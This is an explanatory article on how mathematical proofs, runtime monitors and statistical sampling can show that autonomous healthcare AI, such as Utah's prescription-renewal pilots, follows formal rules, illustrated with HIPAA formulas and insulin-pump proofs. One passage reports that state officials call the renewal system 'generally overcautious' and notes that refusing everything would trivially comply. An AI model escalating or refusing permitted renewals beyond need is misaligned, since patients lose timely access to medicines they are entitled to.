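# Mathematical guarantees that autonomous healthcare AI stays within the rules

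## What would a mathematical guarantee of compliance say?

In the United States, only licensed professionals may legally prescribe medicines. Utah has been testing an exception since January 2026. An AI chatbot from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions, and the state does not enforce some of its licensing rules against the company as long as it follows a written agreement. Four more companies have since joined the program, with AI systems that renew other prescriptions, treat acne or plan physical therapy.

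An agreement of this kind is largely a list of rules about what the software may and may not do. Mathematics can sometimes settle whether software follows them. A mathematical guarantee is a statement that a system satisfies a stated rule, always or with a stated probability, if listed assumptions hold. A guarantee's usefulness depends on the rule, the assumptions, and how we know it holds.

### The Utah pilots

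The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can agree to relax how a particular rule applies to a particular product for a limited time, but the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title says "draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and it runs for twelve months.

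Under these terms the system may renew a prescription that a licensed provider has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew prescriptions for controlled substances, whose supply the law restricts because people misuse them. It may renew only the medicines listed in its formulary, which originally had 192 entries, including acetaminophen, vitamin E, blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives. The state has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat.

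To request a refill, the patient opens an account and verifies their identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard. This check also stops one person from collecting several refills through several accounts. The patient then photographs the old label or the pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with the verified identity. If the software can't match them, the process ends and the patient gets an address for technical support.

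If the label passes, the system checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, for anything more recent. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case, meaning it hands the decision to a human clinician. Otherwise the chatbot takes a medical history focused on the drug: what condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements that might interact with the drug, recent illness, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests needed for it. The system then applies clinical guidelines and sends renewals it judges appropriate to the patient's pharmacy. It sends a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated or raises a safety concern. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

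Legion Health's pilot is narrower. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and must escalate at any sign of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three more pilots that the state had added by early October 2026. Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans.

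A system is autonomous if its decisions take effect without a person approving them first. By that definition, the public record does not show that any of these systems is autonomous yet. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed Doctronic in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

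The state's most recent account is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers the October pilots. In a second phase, the software may send refills straight to the pharmacist, but each group of Doctronic's medicines must now qualify for that phase separately, with the office's approval. The document names no pilot or group of medicines that has qualified. Doctronic's term ends in October 2026, and the office will decide whether to continue it. Legion's pilot also starts with a physician reviewing each case before the prescription goes out, as does Nolla's for its first 100 patients. The other two pilots had not begun on 8 October. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office says it expects companies to publish each pilot's current phase, which should make their progress easier to follow.

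For now, a physician can catch a breach before it reaches a patient, at least in every pilot whose phase is public. A guarantee matters most once the physician no longer makes that check.

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this sort fits one template:

> Under assumptions A, system S satisfies rule R, either always or with probability at least 1 − δ.

The symbol δ (delta) stands for the small probability of failure that the guarantee allows. The formulary rule from Doctronic's agreement can illustrate the parts of the guarantee.

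**The rule R.** Write F for the set of drugs on the formulary, and S(x) for what the system does with case x, which is to renew some drug d, to escalate, or to stop. The rule is that, for every case x, if S(x) is "renew d", then d belongs to F. A rule in this form is a specification, meaning that a machine can check whether a given behaviour obeys it. A guarantee that the system obeys this rule covers only a small part of compliance in the ordinary sense. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement relaxes a handful of provisions and leaves all other federal, state and local law in force, including privacy law and most of the rules on telehealth.

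**The system S.** Whether the rule can be guaranteed depends on what S includes. If S is only the language model that talks to the patient, it can produce almost any text, including the name of a drug that is not on the list. If S also includes everything up to the program that transmits the order to the pharmacy, a single look-up before transmission can ensure that the rule holds, however erratic the language model is.

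Even that look-up needs several **assumptions (A)**. The software must have read the drug's name correctly from the photograph, orders must have no other route to a pharmacy, and the program must consult the current formulary. A system still using the October 2025 list would renew flecainide and pass its own check every time, but breach the current agreement.

Other rules depend more on A. One such rule is that the system should not renew a drug that interacts dangerously with something else the patient takes. This rule can hold only if the system has a complete list of what the patient takes, and much of that list comes from the patient's own answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) is about whether the state should make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. In terms of the template, that is a dispute about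 the assumption that the inputs are complete.

When an assumption fails, the guarantee is still true but no longer applies, and nothing in the mathematics reveals this. It is therefore worth looking for assumptions that are not labelled as such. On its status page for the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that outside testers found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, but that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". The quoted phrase is an assumption about who is using the system. The office attaches no such condition to its statement that hard stops are in place to prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs without authority.

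A guarantee can say that the system complies **always, or with probability at least 1 − δ**. "Always" covers every case that satisfies the assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker, and it is incomplete unless it specifies whether δ applies to each decision or to, say, a year of decisions, because the same δ gives very different guarantees in the two cases. If each renewal has a probability of 0.001 of breaching the rule, the expected number of breaches over 1,000 renewals is one. If the renewals are also independent, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To hold the probability of any breach in 1,000 renewals to 5 per cent, it is enough that each renewal has a breach probability of at most 0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00005. This works whether or not the renewals are independent, because the probability that at least one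 of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities.

### Proof, enforcement and sampling

There are three ways to arrive at a statement of this form. They differ in what someone has to examine.

A proof examines a mathematical description of the system (engineers call this a model, but it is not an AI model) and shows that every behaviour the description permits obeys the rule. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla Health states that its system cannot improvise a treatment and can only select from pathways approved in advance, a claim that would suit this kind of proof. If that description is accurate, proving that the system never prescribes an oral drug only requires checking a finite list of pathways. But the proof is about the description, so it applies to the software patients use only if the two match.

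Enforcement uses a runtime monitor, a program that checks each of the AI's actions against a specification and can block it before it reaches the pharmacy. The rule holds whatever the AI proposes, provided that the monitor is correct, has the right data and cannot be bypassed, so enforcement does not require examining the AI itself. The monitor's checks must also be exact. Doctronic's proposal includes a language model that reviews all patient interactions. It may well catch many errors, but it also makes errors of its own, so it cannot guarantee that the rule always holds.

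Sampling checks past decisions, rather than the design or each decision as it happens. Reviewers count the errors in a sample and compute a confidence bound, which is a limit on the unknown error rate from a method that is right with a stated frequency. The result is that the error rate is at most ε (epsilon), with confidence 1 − δ (delta). Patients may still face errors at a rate of up to ε, and δ is the chance that the sample produces a limit that is too low. The main assumption is that future cases will resemble the sampled ones.

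The table applies each method to two rules from Doctronic's agreement, one exact and one that calls for judgement.

| Kind of guarantee | "Never renew a drug off the formulary" | "Renew only when clinically appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model of the system | For every possible case, the program as described sends no order for an unlisted drug. | No result until someone replaces "appropriate" with exact conditions. A proof then covers those conditions. |
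| Enforcement on each decision | The monitor blocks every order for a drug missing from its list. | The monitor blocks orders that fail exact tests, such as a dose that differs from the latest prescription. An unwise order that passes the tests goes through. |
| Statistical bound from a sample | With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of renewals are for unlisted drugs. | With confidence 1 − δ, physicians would reject at most a fraction ε of renewals, in cases like those in the sample. |

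Sampling is a poor choice for the formulary rule, since a look-up in a list of about 190 names gives "always" with almost no effort. For clinical appropriateness, sampling is the only one of the three that addresses the rule as written. Doctronic's agreement roughly follows this division, with built-in triggers for escalation and physicians' reviews of past cases, and it does not require a proof. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mixes the two kinds of standard in its conditions for the acne and physical-therapy pilots, where a company must show both a high rate of agreement with physicians and "zero missed hard stops" across hundreds of cases. The second condition is a count from a sample, although it sounds like an "always", and zero misses in some hundreds of cases still leaves room for a small error rate.

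### Compliance and good care

Even if someone proved that Doctronic's system never renews a drug that is off the formulary, its patients could still fare badly. Renewing flecainide complied with the formulary rule until the state removed the drug from the list. The same renewal for the same patient was then a breach, although the drug's effect on the heart had not changed. Such a rule reflects what regulators, clinicians and the company thought acceptable when they last revised it, so a system guaranteed to follow it will reproduce their mistakes as well as their good judgement.

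A system could also comply perfectly with both rules in the table by refusing every request, since it would never renew a drug that was off the formulary or inappropriate. Its patients would run out of tablets, and Doctronic's own proposal to the state lists missed medication as a direct cause of poor outcomes. The real system may lean slightly this way. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, officials describe it as generally overcautious, "which is good". Extra caution can't break a rule that begins with "never", but it makes patients wait for a physician to answer the escalation.

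Good care does not guarantee compliance either. Consider a patient on blood-pressure tablets who has lost weight and now feels faint on standing up. A lower dose may be right, but the system would break the agreement if it lowered the dose itself, because a licensed physician has to make that change. Some three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is reassuring about harm but weak evidence of compliance, because the system could have broken the rules many times without hurting anyone. Conversely, perfect compliance with the formulary would not resolve the concerns about side effects and drug interactions that, as ABC News reported, led members of the medical board to want the programme halted.

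A rule requiring "clinically appropriate" decisions tries to close the gap by making good care the rule, but compliance can only be judged against what physicians would have done, and physicians differ. The same state slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. When two competent reviewers disagree about a renewal, there is no settled answer for a monitor to check or a proof to establish. The rate of agreement can still be measured, and a high rate would show that the system decides much as its reviewers do, including in the cases where they are wrong.

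## Which healthcare rules can be written as mathematics?

A guarantee needs a rule that a machine can check, and healthcare rules vary a great deal in how close they come to that. The formulary rule in Doctronic's agreement is almost a formula already, but better notation won't turn the phrase "clinically appropriate" into one.

The difference is what a checker would need to know, so the table sorts four kinds of rule on that basis. Some of its examples come from HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), the main US law on the privacy of health records.

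| Kind of rule | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Renew only drugs on the formulary. | The drug's name and the current list |
| Order in time | Obtain the patient's consent before disclosing their record. | A dated log of consents and disclosures |
| Numerical threshold | Answer a patient's request for their own record within 30 days. | Two dates |
| Judgement | Disclose only the "minimum necessary". Meet the "standard of care". | Someone's opinion of the case |

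### Three rules as formulas

The formulary rule concerns membership of a list. With the date made explicit, it becomes:

> ∀p, d, t: renew(p, d, t) → d ∈ F(t)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", here every patient p, drug d and time t. The expression renew(p, d, t) is true if the system renews drug d for patient p at time t. The arrow means "if … then", ∈ means "belongs to", and F(t) is the formulary in force at time t. The formulary depends on t because the state can revise it, as it did when it removed flecainide.

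For order in time, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, give a simplified privacy policy. Someone who holds health information may send it to another party only if that party is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. In a slightly shorter notation than theirs:

> ∀s, r, m, q, t: send(s, r, m, t) ∧ health(m, q) → (doctor(r, q) ∧ treatment(m)) ∨ ∃t′ (t′ ≤ t ∧ consent(q, s, r, t′))

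Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ∃ means "there is at least one". The left side of the arrow describes sender s sending recipient r a message m at time t, where m carries health information about patient q. The right side gives the two ways to satisfy the policy. Either r is q's doctor and the message is for treatment, or q consented, at some time t′ no later than t (t′ ≤ t), to s sending r the information.

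The 30-day rule needs a comparison of numbers. With time in days:

> ∀q, t: request(q, t) → ∃t′ (t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 30 ∧ reply(q, t′))

If patient q makes a request at time t, there must be a reply at some time t′ between t and t + 30. The upper limit makes this rule a safety property, because the rule is broken if no reply has come by t + 30. Without the limit, the formula would require only that a reply comes eventually, which is a liveness property. No log could ever show a breach of that formula, because the reply might still come later.

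Garg and colleagues take this deadline from a policy that also requires the reply at the earliest feasible time. They represent "feasible" by a symbol that a person has to mark true or false. They do the same for whether the reply contains what the patient asked for, because checking that means reading ordinary prose. So even a rule with a number in it can depend partly on human judgement.

### Formalising HIPAA

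The work on HIPAA starts from contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on information flowing in ways that suit its setting. Patients expect a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) turned parts of the theory into a logic whose rules refer to the person the information is about, how it travels, and what people did before or must do afterwards. They tried this on a handful of clauses, five of them from HIPAA.

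DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, extended the logic to every HIPAA clause about transmitting information. There are 84: 58 permissions, 7 restrictions and 19 exceptions. Together with a financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), the formulas and explanations fill about 120 pages. Their overall structure is short:

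> lawful = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

Each P is a permission and each N a restriction. A disclosure is lawful if at least one permission covers it and it satisfies every restriction, so a restriction overrides any permission it conflicts with. For example, HIPAA permits disclosure for treatment but requires the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes. Sending the notes to another clinic for treatment without that authorisation is unlawful, because it satisfies the permission but violates the restriction.

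An exception to a restriction is added to the formula with "or", which loosens the restriction. For example, a therapist may use notes they wrote for treatment without authorisation. An exception to a permission is added with "and", which tightens the permission. For example, a hospital may report suspected domestic violence only if it also informs the victim.

Giving restrictions precedence works within HIPAA because it is a single law with a consistent design. But a prescribing system has to follow HIPAA, state law and its own agreement at once, and nobody has written one order of precedence for all of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026), which deals with quality control in drug manufacturing, describes satisfying several regulatory frameworks together as an unsolved problem.

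Real records have gaps, which also makes it difficult to check the formulas against them. Garg and colleagues therefore let each atom, an elementary statement in a formula such as doctor(r, q), be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm uses the log to replace every atom it can settle with "true" or "false", then returns a simplified formula containing only the unknown atoms. Suppose the log shows that a clinic sent a patient's list of medicines to someone who is not the patient's doctor. If the log of consents is complete and contains none, the formula reduces to "false", which means the clinic broke the rule. If the log may be missing entries, an auditor only has to find out whether the patient consented before the clinic sent the list.

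*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), a study of the European Union's data protection law, describes software that treats any fact missing from its list as not established. If Legion's system did the same, it could renew a drug for a pregnant patient because nobody had asked whether she was pregnant. With "unknown" as a third value, the system can escalate the case instead.

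How much of HIPAA can a machine check? The formulas contain 881 atoms, and Garg and colleagues class 578 of them as subjective, meaning that a person has to decide whether they hold. One example is whether a hospital suspects that a death resulted from a crime. They estimate that modest design work, such as standard message formats, would make 402 of the 578 mechanical and leave 176 to people. With that work done:

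- in 17 of the 84 clauses, a machine could settle every atom;
- in 24 more, it could settle at least 80 per cent of them;
- in another 29, at least half;
- in 8, some but fewer than half;
- in the last 6, none.

So a machine could fully check about a fifth of the clauses. DeYoung and colleagues also counted 17 clauses that need no human effort per disclosure, and judged that 30 more need only a little work from a trained non-expert. The other 37 need a medical or legal expert, mostly to assess beliefs and professional judgement or to apply other laws.

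These are estimates from reading the clauses. Nobody knew how often each clause applies, so the 17 might cover most of a hospital's daily disclosures or hardly any. The conference version of the auditing work, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that the algorithm ran fast enough for practical use, but the logs were simulated.

The number stays at 17 because some atoms need a reader, not because of the limits of logic. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) reports that an even simpler logic can express all but one of the HIPAA and GLBA clauses that DeYoung and colleagues formalised. A present-day language model could evaluate many of the atoms that need a reader, such as whether a letter mentions a diagnosis, but it would sometimes be wrong, so the guarantee would be statistical instead of exact.

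### Terms with no fixed boundary

Some of the questions left to people have no answer yet, because the legal term involved has no fixed boundary until someone decides a case. Lawyers call this open texture. For example, Legion's system must escalate severe side effects. A seizure is certainly severe and a dry mouth almost certainly isn't, but it's unclear whether drowsiness that makes a patient give up driving counts. More data about the patient won't settle this. Someone has to decide whether "severe" covers the case before anyone can write the answer into a formula.

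Ambiguity is easier to deal with. HIPAA lets a hospital give information to a public health authority to control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues could not tell from the text whether the authority may later use it for another purpose. Either reading can be written as a formula, so a regulator could resolve the ambiguity by choosing one.

The usual way to formalise an open-textured standard is to replace it with a list. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires reasonable efforts to disclose no more than the purpose needs. European law has a similar principle, data minimisation, and Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, write it as a formula that a monitor can check while an AI system is working. For an action with a single purpose, it comes to:

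> C ⊆ N(purpose)

C is the set of data categories that the action uses, N(purpose) is the set necessary for its purpose, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In the paper's example of a shopping assistant, a refund may use an email address and an order number, so a request that adds a date of birth fails the check.

The check is exact only because someone has already decided what N contains, without seeing the individual case. This is reasonable for refunds but riskier in medicine. For example, a list for referrals to a heart specialist might leave out psychiatric history, which matters for the occasional patient whose psychiatric drug affects the heart.

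"Standard of care" is even harder to write as mathematics. It means roughly what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same circumstances, and nobody can list all the circumstances beforehand. Regulators can write exact rules for common situations, but the legal standard also covers uncommon ones.

### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and researchers now use language models to do it. The models' measured error rates depend heavily on the kind of text.

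Tax forms are among the easiest legal texts to write as mathematics. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, chose them because they are concrete and need little interpretation. Their models translated US forms into Lean, a language in which a computer can run programs and check proofs about them. In a single pass, GPT-6 produced programs that calculated 95 per cent of test returns correctly for tax year 2025 and 100 per cent for 2024. Claude Opus 5.5's programs calculated 52.5 per cent correctly for 2025 and 92.2 per cent for 2024. After the researchers' system corrected the programs against worked examples, GPT-6's reached 100 per cent for both years.

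The test returns exercised only about 73 per cent of the branches in the programs, so a perfect score on them does not prove the programs correct. Han and colleagues therefore tried to prove that each of 50 cells from Opus 5.5's translation was equivalent to a reference program, and succeeded for 43. The model was wrong in six of the others, or 12 per cent of the 50. In the last, the reference program was wrong, because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

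Statutes are harder to write as mathematics. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) reports a test on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. The formulas were equivalent for 45 to 67 per cent of rules, depending on the model and the body of law, and for 79 to 95 per cent after a repair procedure.

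Agreement doesn't establish that a formula is right, since a model can drop the same condition both times. A separate language model compared the original rules with the English versions and flagged a change of meaning in about 16 per cent of the rules whose formulas agreed. That check also makes mistakes, so the figure is rough. The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, or thresholds that depend on another quantity. Both are common in medicine, where a maximum dose can depend on kidney function, for example. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using the output in medical devices without independent expert review.

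Contracts gave the worst results. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), five models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements for a solver, which decided whether a given conclusion followed. The answers were right in 42 to 75 per cent of cases, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 48 per cent. All five models were older or smaller than GPT-6, so the scores may be out of date. But the texts also lowered the scores. Many conclusions that a lawyer would accept need an assumption that the contract never states, and two trained annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of the examples.

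Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 per cent when it judged the formulas itself and 74.5 per cent when the solver judged them. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to the models filling in unstated assumptions. The model's answers did not always follow from the formulas, so they cannot support the proof that a guarantee requires.

For privacy law, Nguyen and colleagues found that models handled rules with explicit triggers well but did badly on absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people breach by doing nothing. Wrong translations can also look right. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four legal statements that a model translated into code in January 2024. The human reviewer accepted three wrong translations, including a rule about satellites in which the code measured distance along the ground and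 ignored altitude. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the wrong code ran without errors, and that can still happen.

None of these experiments used a medical rulebook, so the error rates for clinical rules could be better or worse.

### True formula, broken law

A proof that software follows a rule is only as good as the formula that expresses the rule. The consent formula above, for example, ignores revocation. Suppose a patient agrees on Monday that a clinic may send her record to her employer. She withdraws her consent in writing on Wednesday, but the clinic sends the record on Friday anyway. The clinic has broken the law, because HIPAA lets patients revoke an authorisation. The formula is still true, because it only requires consent at some time t′ no later than Friday, and she consented on Monday. A correct proof that the clinic's software always satisfies the formula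 would therefore not rule out this violation.

The same gap appears in recent work. The consent formula in Kahani and colleagues requires an earlier consent for the same purpose, and as written it stays satisfied after the person withdraws. The repair is simple once someone has noticed the problem. It adds a condition inside the brackets after ∃t′:

> ¬∃t″ (t′ < t″ ≤ t ∧ withdraw(q, s, r, t″))

The symbol ¬ means "not", so there must be no withdrawal between the consent and the disclosure. DeYoung and colleagues had already used the same form in their formula for opting out of financial disclosures.

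A correct formula can also fail if its inputs are wrong. In Garg and colleagues' system, the sender tags each message with the kind of information it carries. If a clerk tags a letter as "address" but the letter also mentions a diagnosis, the system never applies the consent rule to the diagnosis.

A formula can match a law's wording even when that wording fails to achieve the law's purpose. GLBA limits how a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it on. DeYoung and colleagues noticed that the limit covers only companies that got the data directly from the bank, so a company that gets the data from one of them is not bound by it. They call this a loophole in the wording, and they found it because writing the formula made them read the clause closely.

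The objection is right, but partial specifications are still useful. Suppose L stands for everything that Doctronic's agreement requires of a renewal, and φ (phi) stands for two of those requirements, that the drug is on the formulary and that a licensed provider has already prescribed it. Every lawful renewal satisfies φ (in symbols, L → φ), so checking φ never blocks a lawful renewal. A system that provably obeys φ can still make unwise renewals, but it can never renew an unlisted drug or start a new one. Rombach and colleagues make the same case for drug manufacturing. A formal model of the process can rule out skipped steps, missing approvals and work done in the wrong order, although formal methods alone cannot verify that a corrective action "addresses the root cause".

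The condition L → φ fails if φ leaves out an exception. For example, a system that required consent for every disclosure would block disease-control reports that HIPAA permits without consent.

A second formula can handle some of the judgement. Let σ (sigma) be a strict set of conditions under which clinicians agree that renewal is always appropriate, such as a listed drug at an unchanged dose, recent normal laboratory results, no new symptoms and no new medicines. If they are right, σ → L → φ. The system can renew when σ holds, refuse when φ fails, and escalate every other case to a physician. Vaguer rules leave more cases to escalate. No proof can establish σ → L, because L contains the word "appropriate", so the clinicians' agreement becomes one of the listed assumptions.

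## What can be proved before a system treats patients?

Proving things about a model of a system is usually called formal verification. When the system treats patients, the model often has to include the patient as well as the software. For example, a proof about an insulin pump's software alone cannot establish that the pump follows the rule to keep blood glucose above 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), because the rule is about the patient's blood.

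To engineers, the controller is the program that makes the decisions, and the plant is whatever it acts on. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, a 2018 work on building controllers together with their proofs, includes insulin delivery as one of its examples, where the plant is the patient's body.

### An insulin controller with one variable

Suppose a pump reads glucose once an hour. It gives one unit of insulin if the reading is 100 or more, and none otherwise. Write G for the current reading and G′ for the next one. A very simple patient model, with made-up numbers, is:

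> G′ = 0.9G + 11 − s·u + m

Here u is the dose (0 or 1), s is how far one unit lowers glucose, and m is the rise from food. Without a dose or food, glucose drifts towards 110. Patients differ and the pump has no information about what they eat, so the model specifies only that s is between 10 and 30 and m is between 0 and 40.

The **reachable set** contains every value that glucose can take under the model. If glucose starts between 90 and 120, it lies between 71 and 149 after one hour and between 71 and about 175 after two. The minimum stays at 71, while the maximum keeps rising towards 410. With more variables, the exact set is hard to compute, so tools enclose it in a simpler, larger shape. If the larger shape contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set.

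A **barrier certificate** gives the same assurance without computing the set. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions. B is zero or positive at every permitted starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and can never go from zero or positive to negative in one step. For this pump, B(G) = G − 70 works for any starting value of at least 70. The third condition needs two cases:

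- If G is at least 70 but below 100, the pump gives no insulin, so G′ is at least 0.9 × 70 + 11 = 74.
- If G is 100 or more, the pump gives one unit, so G′ is at least 0.9 × 100 + 11 − 30 = 71.

So if one reading is at least 70, the next one is too, and so is the reading at every later hour. Those two lines of arithmetic prove this for every sequence of meals and every sensitivity in the ranges, which no amount of testing could do.

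They don't cover a patient whose glucose falls by 40 per unit, because a reading of 100 could lead to 61. The designer can include this patient by raising the dosing threshold to 110, since 0.9 × 110 + 11 − 40 = 70. But then everyone else goes without insulin at readings between 100 and 110. A pump that never gave insulin would also satisfy the floor, so a useful specification needs a ceiling too.

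A model can also have the wrong structure. Real insulin keeps working for hours. Suppose one unit lowers glucose by 30 in total, as the model allows, but half of the drop comes an hour late. A patient who starts at 120 and eats nothing would then have readings of 104, 74.6 and 63.1. The patient received the second dose while the first was still working, and a model with one variable can't represent the insulin already in the body.

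### What researchers have proved about medical devices

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove a floor and a ceiling for a model that does keep track of insulin. They use the Bergman minimal model, which has three variables: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed action of insulin on glucose. With g for glucose in mg/dL and X for insulin's action, the glucose equation is:

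> dg/dt = −S(g − g₀) − X·g + D

The left side is the rate at which glucose changes. S is how strongly the body pulls glucose back towards its resting level g₀, and D is the inflow from food. The theorem is that glucose always stays between 70 and 180 and the pump never exceeds its maximum rate, for every patient whose parameters lie in stated ranges and every meal up to a stated size.

Like the barrier certificate, the proof checks the boundaries. At the floor of 70 mg/dL, the controller commands no insulin, but some is still acting. With the model's average S of 0.028 per minute and a resting level of 80, the body raises glucose by 0.028 × (80 − 70) = 0.28 mg/dL per minute, while the leftover insulin lowers it by 70X. Glucose rises only if X is below 0.004 per minute. The theorem therefore requires a limit on leftover insulin, as well as conditions on the pump's strength and how fast the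 body clears insulin.

Singh and colleagues don't give values for several quantities in these conditions, including the largest meal, so they haven't shown that the theorem covers the meals they simulated. The controller also has to estimate two of the three variables, and the proof assumes that the estimation errors never exceed three standard deviations. A normally distributed error exceeds that limit about 0.3 per cent of the time.

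In 300 three-day simulations with the three-variable Bergman model, glucose never left the range. Singh and colleagues then tested the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables. With three meals a day, its six virtual patients spent an average of 93.4 per cent of the time in range, far above the clinical target of 70 per cent. Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL, but it rose above 180 mg/dL in every patient. The theorem rules out such rises for the Bergman model, and extending it to the 13-variable model is an open problem.

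The comparison also shows how badly a controller can perform when it uses another patient's parameters. One rival method used parameters from a first patient to treat a second, whose insulin sensitivity was three times as high. The second patient's blood glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 35 per cent of the time.

Earlier work on medical devices needed much less knowledge of the body. In 2011 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the US Food and Drug Administration verified a model of the software in a pump for pain relief. They proved, for example, that the pump gives no extra dose during its start-up test, and this proof needed no model of the patient. In 2012 Zhihao Jiang, Rahul Mangharam and colleagues, also at Pennsylvania, verified a model of a pacemaker connected to a simple model of the heart, which could beat at any moment within wide time limits. They proved that the gap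 between beats of the lower chambers never exceeds a set maximum. The heart model included only timing, so the proof doesn't show that any beat pumps enough blood.

Proving that a system follows rules about glucose requires modelling more of the body's physiology, and the guarantees are often weaker. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) describes insulin controllers designed for a model with nine variables. The method gives a range for the probability that glucose stays safe, with 99 per cent confidence, rather than a proof that it always will.

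All these proofs are about one device acting alone. They would cover a second device that changed the patient's glucose only if its effect stayed within the limits already assumed for meals and sensitivity.

### Learned controllers and average harm

Some newer insulin controllers learn their behaviour by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues say that learned controllers generally lack formal guarantees. Constrained reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm by adding a condition to the training goal:

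> maximise E[benefit] subject to E[harm] ≤ d

E stands for the average over patients and over chance events, and d is the permitted amount of harm. Suppose harm is the share of time below 70, and d is 1 per cent. In a group of 1,000 patients, 950 could spend no time below 70 while the other 50 spend 20 per cent of their time there, or nearly five hours a day. The average is exactly 1 per cent, so the controller satisfies the condition.

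Some versions instead limit the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, which would catch this example. But that is still an average, and training may satisfy that limit only approximately. A barrier certificate covers each patient separately, as long as the patient fits the model.

### Verifying a neural network

Learned controllers are usually neural networks, and researchers can sometimes verify the network itself. The property has a standard form:

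> for every input x in X, the output N(x) is not in U

X is a set of inputs and U is a set of unacceptable outputs. For an insulin controller, X could be all readings below 100 and U all doses above zero.

Many neural networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once a tool fixes which units are on, the whole network is linear and easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, too many to check one by one.

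Guy Katz and co-authors showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that asking whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. Someone who is told the right on-off pattern can check the answer quickly, but a fast method for finding bad inputs in every network would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For a condition "a or b or c", where each letter is 0 or 1, a single unit can compute:

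> 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

The result is 1 if at least one letter is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the results for a long list of such conditions, and the total can reach its maximum exactly when the puzzle has a solution. These puzzles, known as 3-SAT, are NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP question.

NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, though, and many practical ones are easier. Most leading tools push a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and enclose the possible outputs, as with reachable sets. The enclosure can be too loose. Suppose two units both output x, which is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that only tracks each unit's range gets −1 to 1. It then has to split the inputs or the units into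 cases and try again. For large networks, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools are usually sound but incomplete, so their proofs are valid but they can fail to prove something true.

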